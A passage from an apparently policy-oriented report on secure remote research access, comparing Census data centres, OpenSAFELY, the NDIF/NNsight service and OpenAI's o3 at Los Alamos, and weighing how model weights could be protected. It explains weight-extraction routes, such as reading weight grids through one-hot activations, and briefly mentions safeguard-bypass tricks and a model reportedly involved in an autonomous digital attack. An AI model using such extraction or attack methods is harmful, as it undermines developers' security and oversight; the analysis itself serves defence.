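| Papers using the confidential data | 0.005 | about +0.006 (116–118%) |
| Papers in leading journals | 0.126 | about +0.023 (18%) |
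| Publications weighted by citations | 4.9 | +1.24 to +1.71 (25–35%) |

Policy documents also cited the economists' work more often.

Universities had to apply for a centre, so the successful ones might have been improving anyway. Several checks make this unlikely. Before the centres opened, output at the future hosts was not growing faster than at other universities. Theoretical economists, who have little use for the data, gained nothing. The results also held when Nagaraj and Tranchero left out the people who had won the grants to set up the centres. Geography also partly determined which universities got a centre. Stanford got one only in 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one.

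In a department with 50 empirical economists, a centre would add about one paper using the data every three years, but more than one paper in a leading journal every year. Direct use of the data can therefore account for only about a quarter of the gain in leading-journal papers. When Nagaraj and Tranchero excluded everyone who had used the data, the estimated effects fell by only 21–25%.

They attribute the rest to spillovers, in which economists near a centre learn of colleagues' findings and take up similar topics and methods. Their evidence is that only economists who cited research based on the data, or whose departments included people using it, showed gains. This is suggestive, but having a centre nearby makes economists more likely to cite such research, so the centre itself affected which economists were in each group. The finding that a centre increases use of the data is better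 supported.

Use of the data fell by more than half 50 miles from a centre, even though people could travel there or work with someone who had access. Beyond five miles, the users were mainly researchers with outside funding, who could pay an assistant to go through vetting and sit in the room for them. Researchers whose institutions don't belong to a centre's consortium also usually pay $15,000–20,000 a year. A later analysis, *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026), found that the users were still mostly established researchers at prestigious institutions.

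The study compares economists who had a secure room nearby with those who lived or worked farther from one. None of them had the records on their own computer, so the study does not measure what economists lose by not having a copy. If 50 miles is enough to halve use, then months of vetting and six-week checks probably put off many people too. Fewer than 4% of the economists had published anything with the data. A remote facility for AI models would remove the travel, but it could easily keep the other obstacles.

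### Code that runs where its author cannot look

An economist at an FSRDC can scroll through the actual records, but a researcher using OpenSAFELY cannot. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY for studying family doctors' records, and it covers tens of millions of patients in England.

Researchers write their analysis code using randomly generated dummy data, then submit it to the system, which runs it automatically on the real records. They inspect the resulting tables and graphs through a tool called Airlock, which blocks very large files and certain file types, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). Anything they want to release for publication must pass a further check for details that could identify a patient. By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the system for more than 200 projects and over 100 published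 outputs, according to OpenSAFELY (2026).

The public can follow what researchers do with the records. In September 2025, OpenSAFELY's *Event log* listed a University of Bristol study of illness after COVID-19 that had reached 836 of its 896 jobs. The entry gave the user's name and the starting time to the second. The log also includes failed runs. OpenSAFELY links to all the analysis code ever run there. It can publish the code without a privacy review because researchers write it using only dummy data, so they have no patient details to put in it. An FSRDC can't assume its code is free of confidential details, because its researchers write code while working with real records.

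The arrangement makes exploration harder. A biostatistician quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that real data often have a more complex structure than random substitutes, so a test that works on the dummy data may miss problems in the real records. The researcher then has to diagnose the problem from summary output and error logs. The logs can also leak patient data, because a researcher debugging a program could accidentally print a few rows of it, with the names replaced by codes. In December 2025 OpenSAFELY therefore began showing users only the last 10 kilobytes of each log.

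The code runs automatically, but people still decide who may use the system. OpenSAFELY opened to research beyond COVID-19 in February 2026, with applications due by April 30 and decisions promised by May 31, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non covid research from today* (2026). NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026) record an advisory group still considering applications, including one on bowel cancer testing, more than two months after decisions were due. The pilot ends on March 31, 2027, according to NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, so a team approved in mid-August would have less than eight months unless the government extended it.

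### Why a clean record proves little

OpenSAFELY's logs were shortened as a precaution against a possible leak, and the notice did not report a breach. Outsiders would have trouble judging how often confidential data escape from the FSRDCs. Researchers must report any suspected breach at once to their administrator and the programme's directors, and outside office hours to the Bureau's computer incident team. These reports stay within the programme unless someone publishes them. The Bureau also tries to avoid even the perception of disclosure, because people who fear exposure may stop answering its surveys. That risk is a good reason for strict rules, but it gives officials little incentive to publicise small failures.

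The officials would miss some failures too. Someone who works out a competitor's sales from a published table has no reason to tell anyone. Even if 600 projects had all finished without a breach, the true risk per project could still be as high as one in 200, at the usual 95% confidence level.

OpenSAFELY's public log is better evidence about authorised users, since anyone can read what they ran, but it wouldn't reveal an intruder who copied the records directly from the servers.

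### From records to weights

Thin clients would protect model weights better than they protect records. The Bureau lets researchers keep their phones in the room, and a single photograph of a screen could expose someone's tax return. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte weights file the same way would take about 156 million photographs, at 10,000 characters each.

A statistical office has to stop every row of data from leaving, because each one describes a person or firm that was promised confidentiality. AI model weights are different, because a thousandth of a weights file is almost useless to a thief. A facility for AI models could therefore release most small numerical results after a quick automatic check, so the Bureau's six weeks are a poor guide to how long its delays would be.

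Large outputs are much harder to review. A statistical table is much smaller than the records it summarises, so the Bureau can have people examine it. The experiment on 2,000 sentences described earlier would produce about 27 billion activations, over five million times the number of estimates that triggers extra review at an FSRDC. Even the finished detector, with its 7,168 numbers, would exceed that threshold.

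The running total is probably the most useful part of the Bureau's method. A facility could count everything a team takes out over a project's lifetime and compare it with the size of the model. At one number per 30 parameters, Kimi K3's allowance would be about 93 billion numbers, enough for only three such experiments. But the Bureau chose its ratio for people and firms, and a different one may suit weights. A facility would also need separate limits for each layer, because activations from one layer reveal much more about that layer than about the rest of the model.

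Counts of this kind would not stop distillation. Statistical offices don't have this problem, because a reader can't use a table of average wages to produce new tables from the same survey. The offices' output checkers only need to look for traces of the confidential records.

Open-weight models could serve the same purpose as OpenSAFELY's dummy data. A team could develop its program on a small public model, then send the finished version to run on the guarded one. The small model would be a more realistic substitute than randomly generated patients are, but it might lack the behaviour the team wanted to study, and the team would discover this only after the real run.

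The threat of prison is a strong deterrent for an economist with a career in the United States. It would be a weaker deterrent for an agent whom a foreign government could bring home, and it would not stop a hacker abroad who has stolen a researcher's login. A facility guarding weights from rival states would need to assume that some of its vetted users, or people posing as them, were working for those states. It would also have to be more selective than OpenSAFELY about publishing code. Programs that count hospital admissions are safe to share, but a program that draws out a model's ability to attack computer networks could help the attackers the facility is trying to keep out.

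## The National Deep Inference Fabric: remote experiments inside a model

Economists can do most of their work with summary statistics, but some AI researchers have to read and change the numbers inside a running model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a 2023 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, examines which researchers need this kind of access. Bucknall and Trager recorded what access 66 AI safety papers had used and interviewed 12 researchers.

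| Research area | Papers | Used a model only through an API | Common needs besides prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment: making models behave as people want | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning, families of related models |
| Evaluation: measuring abilities and safety | 15 | 5 | Families of related models |
| Interpretability: explaining how models work inside | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing activations |
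| Robustness: making models harder to trip up | 7 | 1 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning |

None of the 44 alignment and interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Nearly all used either a model built by the researchers' own organisation or one with published weights. Evaluators were able to work with prompts alone much more often.

The sample probably over-represents people with inside access, because Bucknall and Trager began with the publications of five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited them. A survey of published papers also misses the research that nobody could do. In the interviews, seven academics said that lack of access often decided whether a project went ahead, and one spoke of "entire projects that we might have done". Another wanted to study how models keep track of variables, for example when a user says that x stands for one word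 and y for another. ChatGPT did this easily, but the large open models of the time did it so badly that the researcher wondered whether they contained any mechanism worth looking for.

Bucknall and Trager list 19 kinds of access, from plain prompting to changing a model's parameters. They recommend that companies offer trusted researchers a "research API" with token scores, fine-tuning, continued access to old versions, and more information about each model. These core features do not include reading activations, even though interpretability was the largest group in their sample. They expected this to become more important if interpretability produced reliable methods.

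### Auditing from the outside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) take a stricter position in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can only send prompts may find a failure, but no finite number of prompts can show that there are none. Gradients make the search much more efficient, because the auditor can use them to calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues also favour letting auditors fine-tune models.

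One of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only send prompts is limited to comparing the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. If the auditor could also read the model's activations, its internal state, they could train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If no classifier could do this, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

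The classifier would probably succeed, because a capable model given the statement "I'm a conservative" is very likely to represent that fact somewhere, even if it doesn't affect the answer. To test for an effect, the auditor would have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes, which requires write access as well as read access.

Some people in the field doubt that auditors need so much access. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor who does black-box work for a living was "not very impressed" by the argument for deeper access and criticized academics for writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

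How much access a researcher needs seems to depend on the question. Someone checking whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men needs its decisions and little else, but someone looking for a hidden backdoor is unlikely to guess the input that triggers it.

Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box access", in which an outsider can run any procedure on a model's internals but cannot copy its parameters. Their co-author David Bau, of Northeastern University in Boston, leads a project that provides something close to this for open models.

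### A public service for open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service for running experiments inside large models hosted on someone else's computers. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for it. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, an entry in a database of government awards, lists it as a four-year award dated May 2024. The entry shows $6.2 million committed so far, up from $1.6 million at the start, so the money is apparently coming in instalments.

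The models run on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Users need an account and either a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and models from the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 family. In April 2026, NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also showed OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and NDIF offered there to load other models on request. The largest model shown there was the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

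That is about a seventh of the size of Kimi K3. One version of NDIF's home page lists one machine with eight H200 processors and six smaller machines with four A40s each. The eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter but not for Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file.

NDIF's developers wanted to close a gap between the models people release and the models people study. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024. Of the papers published since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%. They attribute much of this to the cost and difficulty of running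 big models. Some researchers presumably also prefer small models because they are easier to understand, and a shared service won't change that preference.

NDIF reports more than 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations. The citations are a poor measure of the service's use because its software also runs on researchers' own machines. The project is trying to attract neuroscientists too. *NDIF*, a conference abstract from 2026, compares changing a model's activations to lesion studies, in which scientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain.

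### From a laptop to the model and back

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python library. The library first downloads an outline of the model, which contains the names and dimensions of the layers but no weights. The researcher then writes instructions that refer to the outline, such as "take the output of layer 10, set these three numbers to zero and keep the final answer".

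In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight records these instructions as a graph instead of running them immediately. Each point in the graph is an operation or a value, and the arrows show what depends on what. Two kinds of arrow connect the experiment to the model. A "getter" takes a value from the model's calculation, and a "setter" puts one back. The combined graph can't contain loops, so a value from layer 20 can't change layer 5 in the same run.

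NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where it joins a queue. The model is already in memory. When the calculation reaches a layer the experiment refers to, the server runs the researcher's operations and continues with the altered numbers. A very large model is spread over many processors, and each receives the whole graph and handles its own slice of the weights. At the end, the server returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

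The changes last for one run, so the next user gets the original model, which makes sharing practical. Garçon, an internal tool that Anthropic described in 2021, let researchers attach any code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this made it unsafe for two people to share a copy of the model. Each user had to load a separate one, which for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take at least 810 gigabytes of processor memory.

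NNsight can also test an experiment before sending it, using placeholder data that has the right dimensions but no content. This catches many of the programming mistakes that would otherwise force a researcher to queue again.

### Moving the Louvre to Rome

A short example from the same paper uses Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The researcher gives it two prompts:

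- The Colosseum is located in the city of
- The Louvre is located in the city of

Without intervention, the model continues the second sentence with "Paris". In the experiment, the server runs both sentences together as far as the sixth layer. At that layer, it copies the 4,096 activations for the last token of "Colosseum" over those for the last token of "Louvre". The remaining layers run as usual, and the model continues the Louvre sentence with "Rome".

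This technique is called activation patching. Researchers usually want to know how far the answer moved as well as whether it flipped, so they compare the scores that the model gives to the two cities:

effect = (Rome − Paris, with the swap) − (Rome − Paris, without it)

A large positive number means the swapped activations carried information that pushes the model towards Rome. A researcher can repeat the swap at every layer and token to map where that information is at each stage of the calculation. A single swap can't show which piece of information mattered, because it replaces all the information the model has computed about the Louvre by that point, including that it is a museum and that it is in France.

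Very little data has to cross the network. The researcher sends two sentences and a few instructions, a few kilobytes at most. The size of the reply depends on what the researcher saves. The published example saves the model's full output, a score for each of about 128,000 possible tokens at every position in both sentences. At roughly 12 tokens per sentence, that is about three million numbers, or about 6 megabytes at two bytes each. If the server calculated the effect itself and returned only that, the reply would be one number.

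The difference matters little for Llama, but it would matter for a secret model. An attacker needs complete lists of scores to recover a model's final layer by the method described earlier. A couple of hundred runs like this one, with varied prompts, would probably supply enough lists for a model with 4,096 activations per layer.

### How much time it saves

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on batches of 32 sentences, both on a supercomputer node that the researcher had to set up and through NDIF. The last column below, calculated from their measurements, gives the number of runs at which the two total times, including setup, would be equal.

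| Model | Loading, own node | Loading, NDIF | One run, own node | One run, NDIF | Runs to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 8 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s | 114 |

NDIF saves time by having the model ready, but communication makes each run slightly slower. The paper says that running remotely improves runtime for models with 3 billion or more parameters. Its own figures for the OPT family, which Meta released in 2022, don't quite support this, because patching was faster on the researcher's node at every size from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. NDIF is faster only if loading time is included.

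A half-second delay matters little to most users. Llama 3.1 70B needs about 140 gigabytes of GPU memory at two bytes per parameter, and many university groups have no hardware that can hold it. Without NDIF, they would have to use a smaller model.

Users have to share the server, which handled one request at a time when it was tested with up to 100 simulated users asking for activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, and waiting times became less predictable. The developers planned to combine several users' requests in a single run.

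The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a model. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster at patching, because a Petals user has to download the activations, change them on their own computer and send them back in the middle of the calculation. This is encouraging for a secure facility because it means running experiments next to the weights can improve speed as well as security.

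### Weights that nobody needs to steal

NDIF doesn't have to protect the weights of its models, because anyone can get them elsewhere. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the lack of closed models as a key limitation. Their system gives users a copy of the parameters, but this is to stop one person's experiment from damaging another's. The project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists access to model parameters as a feature.

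Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, hoped that the same software would later give researchers access to closed models. He proposed contracts that forbid users to extract weights, hosts that don't compete with the developer, and a limit on outgoing data so low that stealing a large model would use up the whole service's allowance for many months or years.

If downloads were limited so that copying Kimi K3's file took a year, all users would share about 50 kilobytes per second. With that split evenly among twenty teams, a thief with one account would need twenty years to copy the file. The team with 2,000 sentences, which wanted 27 gigabytes of activations, would wait about four months. The complete scores from the Louvre experiment would take around 40 minutes, and the single number no noticeable time. Bau argues that users could do the full range of legitimate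 work with very small downloads. That is probably true of patching, but less so of research that begins with looking through raw activations for a pattern.

A data limit also doesn't prevent smaller thefts, which NNsight makes easy. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of activations by a grid of weights. If a user sets the first activation to 1 and all the others to 0, the result is the first column of the grid. NNsight lets users choose different activations for every token, so on Llama 3.1 8B a user could read out a whole grid of 59 million weights with a single prompt of 14,336 tokens. Forbidding users to ask for the parameters would not prevent this. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that returning products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the parameters.

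A facility with secret weights would therefore have to restrict what the code can do. The Louvre experiment only needs to copy activations from one prompt to another and compare two scores. An operator could offer this as a fixed command, along with others that set activations to zero or to their average, and refuse commands that write arbitrary numbers into one step and read the result of the next. This would rule out some experiments, including one of the paper's examples, which sets three chosen activations to 10 and makes the model finish "The truth is the" with a word like "lie".

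The graph format would help with this kind of checking, because a program can compare a list of known operations with a list of permitted ones. NNsight has since become more flexible. According to PyPI's *nnsight*, the download page for the November 2026 version, researchers should write "ordinary Python", which the software runs in step with the model. NDIF restricts the Python modules that remote code may use, but general code is still much harder to check than a list of operations. The draft SL5 standard goes further than NDIF and calls for signed code and a ban on interactive coding.

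The operator would also have to limit the content of the results it returns, as well as their size. A sample program in the NNsight paper trains a small function to predict one layer's output from the previous layer's output, then returns that function to the user. This is harmless on an open model, but if the model were secret, a user could run a larger version of the program and download a working imitation of the layer without ever requesting a weight. Detectors like the one for false statements are safer to release because they reduce thousands of activations to one answer.

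Finally, a closed version of NDIF would need to vet its users. The current requirements, an account and a US collaborator, are reasonable for free computing time but wouldn't keep out a foreign intelligence service. The statistical offices' background checks take months, and similar checks would make NDIF much less convenient than it is now.

### NDIF against the researchers' list

The next table compares NDIF with the 19 kinds of access that Bucknall and Trager identified. The last column is an estimate of what access could still be offered if the weights were secret and the host imposed the restrictions above.

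| Group | Kinds of access on the list | NDIF with open models | With secret weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Prompting; token scores; choice of sampling method | All three | Most, with scores for a few tokens only |
| Fine-tuning | On examples; with one's own loss function; by reinforcement learning | Mainly small add-ons, with any loss function | Add-ons that stay inside the facility |
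| Inspecting | Parameters; activations; gradients; data passed between layers; custom calculations | All five | Calculations that return short summaries |
| Modifying | Parameters; activations; data passed between layers; custom changes | All four, for the length of a run | A menu of approved changes |
| Background | Training data; snapshots from during training; model families; technical details | Whatever the developer has published | Whatever the developer agrees to share |

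NDIF offers all 12 kinds of access for sampling, inspecting and modifying, but is weaker on fine-tuning. Researchers can train a small set of extra weights on the server and download the result, and the paper includes a program that does this on Llama 3.1 70B. Retraining a whole model takes several times as much memory as running it, and would occupy a machine that other people were waiting to use.

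Keeping weights secret would hinder interpretability researchers the most, since they inspect and modify models more than other researchers do, and would hinder evaluators only a little. But some of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had given up projects because the abilities they wanted to study appeared only in the best closed models, which NDIF can't host. For them, even a short list of approved changes to such a model might be more useful than complete freedom with Llama.

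## OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos

NDIF cannot host closed models, but a US nuclear weapons laboratory began running one in 2025. On January 30 of that year, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos shares Venado with Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia in Albuquerque. All three laboratories work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

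The main secret in this case was the researchers' own data. A scientist with a question about a warhead can't type it into a commercial website, so the model had to run where the data was kept. Sandia had already solved an easier version of this problem, for questions that were sensitive but unclassified. From May 2024, according to Sandia Lab News, its staff could put these to a separate copy of ChatGPT in Sandia's own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud. For classified questions, OpenAI handed over the weights. Any protection the weights get at Los Alamos comes largely from rules written for nuclear secrets.

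### Briefcases

In May 2025 OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. The fullest account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, for which Joshua Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026. Hand delivery makes sense for a file that fits on a few drives, because nobody has to open a network connection into the machine. Keating doesn't mention whether OpenAI had encrypted the drives or what happened to them afterwards, and any drive kept without being erased would be another copy of the weights.

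Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that Venado would move to a classified network, and in mid-May the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the move as under way. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running and that the move had happened "earlier this year". NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text but mentioned only OpenAI's "latest o-series" models. Vox dates the move to August. These accounts are consistent with a move that started in spring and finished in summer. In that case, the weights may have spent up to three months on a less protected network, but the accounts don't make clear whether they did.

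### The 15,000 scientists

News reports greatly exaggerated the number of users. The Albuquerque Journal wrote that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to Venado and its OpenAI models, and Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI would give about 15,000 scientists access to its latest models. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), which gives it as the approximate number of scientists at all 17 national laboratories. OpenAI named only three of those laboratories as users of the model on Venado.

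Scientists elsewhere in the system use OpenAI's products through other routes. The announcements by OpenAI, Los Alamos and the NNSA don't include the number of Venado users.

### What users can do with the model

Vox found that people at the three laboratories type questions at their desktop computers and read the answers, much as the public does with ChatGPT, which establishes that they have black-box access. Officials would not let Keating try the system. The announcements don't mention whether anyone may fine-tune the model or read or change its activations.

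The evidence of anything more is weak. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as training data for AI, but doesn't identify which AI. *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Radha Bahukutumbi, a Los Alamos physicist, is training language models to work on nuclear fusion, but these could easily be open models. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a lobbying leaflet from the laboratory, says sustained investment would allow it to build frontier-class models from weapons-test data, which suggests it had not yet done so.

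Fine-tuning o3 on weapons data could also put nuclear secrets into its weights, because models can memorise parts of their training data. The weights, already OpenAI's trade secret, might then be a state secret too, and the laboratory presumably could not return them to the company.

Scientists can use a model on Venado as a tool, but nothing published so far shows that they can study the model itself. The hardware wouldn't prevent such study, because anyone with full administrative control of the machine could in principle read every activation, unless OpenAI has locked the software in some way it hasn't described.

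### Who looks after the copy

The weights are at Los Alamos, which a contractor, Triad National Security, manages for the NNSA. The laboratory's administrators therefore probably look after them, but the announcements don't confirm this or explain who may copy the weights and who must delete them when the agreement ends. OpenAI planned to work with Microsoft to deploy the model, so some Microsoft staff may also have needed access.

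OpenAI keeps its own copy of the model weights and has some say over how the laboratories use theirs. For work on nuclear security, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers who hold security clearances. It did not say whether reviewers can refuse a project, or whether they review each project or only broad categories of work.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, block an account or withdraw the model overnight. OpenAI can't do any of this from its offices when the model runs on a closed network, so the laboratory has to monitor requests itself. The laboratories also gain some independence. If OpenAI retired o3 everywhere else, a Los Alamos scientist could still repeat last year's experiment on the same model, if the contract allowed it.

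### Borrowed clearances and borrowed wires

The three laboratories have shared classified supercomputers for decades. One laboratory runs the machine, and cleared scientists at the other two log in over encrypted links. Trinity, an earlier machine at Los Alamos, worked this way, and El Capitan at Livermore does now. Big weapons simulations can occupy thousands of processors for days or weeks, so the laboratories propose projects for a share of the time, and teams plan their runs well in advance.

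People want a chatbot to answer within seconds or minutes and can't plan their questions months ahead, so a chatbot suits this system less well in this respect. How long they wait depends on how many processors the laboratory sets aside for the model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." This dependence makes an outage more serious.

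Researchers could use OpenAI's model with clearances, terminals and links that already existed. Economists at the Census Bureau's centres usually wait three or four months for vetting, but a Livermore physicist who already works on classified machines has been vetted. These existing arrangements probably explain much of why three institutions could share a closed model within seven months of signing an agreement. Members of an outside AI safety group would first need clearances, and the government would need a reason to grant them.

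Material from a classified network also needs a review before it can be made public. Los Alamos numbers each document it approves, including its press release about o3 (LA-UR-25-28766). The review matters little to a physicist who asks the model for help with a calculation, because that work was going to stay classified anyway. But it would be a burden for someone measuring how often the model lies, since such studies are usually meant for publication.

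### An old model

Isolation also makes the model go out of date, a problem the census centres and NDIF hardly face. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos reported that the older o3 was running.

| Date | Event | Days since o3's public release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 0 |
| May 2025 | Weights arrive at Los Alamos | 15–45 |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 113 |
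| August 28, 2025 | Los Alamos reports o3 running on Venado | 134 |

The 134 days are an upper limit, because the model may have been running before the laboratory announced it. Most of the delay came after the weights arrived.

Government users of the ordinary cloud service have waited less. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* on June 26, 2026, that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 first to customers whom the US government had cleared. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by August 4, 39 days later, GPT-5.6 models were available for government work through a version of ChatGPT authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Los Alamos, which was installing such a model for the first time, on a machine that was changing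 networks, so a second delivery should be quicker.

How often a facility updates its model matters at least as much as how fast. Suppose each update takes L months from a model's public release to its first use on the closed machine, and updates arrive every U months. The model is L months old when it starts work and L + U months old when its replacement arrives, so its average age is:

L + U/2

If installation takes 4.4 months (L, or 134 days) and the model is updated once a year, users work with a model that is on average 10.4 months old. Halving the installation time would reduce that to 8.2 months. Keeping the slow installation but updating every three months would reduce it to 5.9. The formula assumes that the developer always has a new model ready, which is nearly true at the current pace. But quarterly updates would require four deliveries a year, each with its own approval and testing.

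It is unclear whether the laboratories have replaced o3. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) mentions "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming any. In 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory marked the partnership's first year by reporting increased use of "super intelligence models" on the machine. The phrase may not refer to a new model, because the laboratory now also files its AI news under the heading "Super Intelligence". If Venado was still running o3 when GPT-5.6 reached other government users, its model was almost 16 months old.

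Memory is unlikely to be the obstacle. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each with at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory. Seventeen chips could hold Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file, so the whole machine has room for about 150 copies.

A scientist who wants a summary of a long report may not notice that the model is old, but a safety researcher studying how the newest models behave would be looking at the wrong one. Security fixes also arrive late. If OpenAI learns how to block a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, the copy on a closed network stays vulnerable until somebody carries in an update. But installing a model late also lets a lab learn from problems others have had with it. Kelley notes that one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack only weeks before the government version went live.

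### The projects that lost their machine

Venado opened in 2024 as a machine for open science, and researchers used it in its first year for work on new materials, disease and the power grid. When OpenAI announced the agreement, it also listed renewable energy and astrophysics among Venado's uses. The laboratory says it had always planned to move Venado to the secure network and then use it for national security research, such as studying how plutonium ages.

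According to Vox, the move cut off some scientific projects that were still running, and this was a large part of the reason for buying two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less secret science. In August 2025 Los Alamos expected to install a new machine for basic science in 2026, and in spring 2026 Vox reported that both machines would start that summer. By July, NNSA (2026) expected only a first test server that summer, with full deployment of the two systems in 2027 and 2028. Scientists who lost Venado in 2025 would therefore wait at least 16 months for its successor, though some could presumably use other computers until then.

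A computer can't easily serve both open and classified users, because once it has held classified data, its owners can't simply reconnect it to an open network. A shared facility that needs to serve both would have to buy two sets of machines, and would then have two copies of the weights.

### One more copy, behind a good fence

Venado's users have clearances and its network has no connection to the internet. A stolen password is therefore far less useful than at a facility that people log in to from their offices, because the attacker would also need to get onto the classified network. This also makes large-scale distillation from abroad very hard, though an insider could still carry the model's answers out on a memory stick.

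Sharing one machine was also safer than installing the model three times. If each laboratory's copy has a 3% chance of being stolen in a year, three separate copies have an 8.7% chance of at least one theft. The chance for the shared machine is 3.3%, which is 3% for its single copy plus the earlier figure of 0.1% for each of the three institutions' remote access.

Compared with leaving the model on OpenAI's servers, though, the installation created an additional copy, which in the earlier example added about three percentage points of risk. The true figure for o3 at Los Alamos is probably lower, because a thief who wanted OpenAI's technology could instead attack the company, which has newer models. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects the laboratories' partners to become the more attractive targets as the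 laboratories become harder to penetrate. It also warns that closed networks can still be attacked, and that the unclassified systems around them, where staff prepare data and collaborate with companies, are easier to enter.

The same commentary warns that if hackers tried to steal model weights from a nuclear laboratory, the US government might mistake the intrusion for nuclear espionage and retaliate much more harshly than it would over a theft from an ordinary commercial data centre. That prospect may deter some attackers, but such a mistake could also lead to a crisis between nuclear powers. A weapons laboratory therefore seems a poor choice of host when another secure site would do.

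Clearances don't remove the insider threat, either. Klaus Fuchs had official permission to work on the bomb at Los Alamos during the Second World War, and he passed its design to the Soviet Union. He could carry much of what mattered in his head and in handwritten notes, which nobody could do with o3's weights. An insider trying to steal them would need to get a drive past the guards or find an accomplice among the administrators.

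Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data off any accessible network, including the closed one, because it is so sensitive. Grider showed Keating the cabinet of magnetic tapes that hold this data. A robot fetches a tape when someone needs it. Weights can't have this protection while people are using them, because the model has to stay in the memory of running processors to answer questions all day.

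## Government testing of frontier models in the United States and Britain

Los Alamos got OpenAI's model as a tool for its own work. Other parts of government want to test new models for dangerous abilities, preferably before public release. In the United States and Britain, they rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The government created it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and had renamed it again by November 2026. Its new remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations and concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

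### Models with their safeguards off

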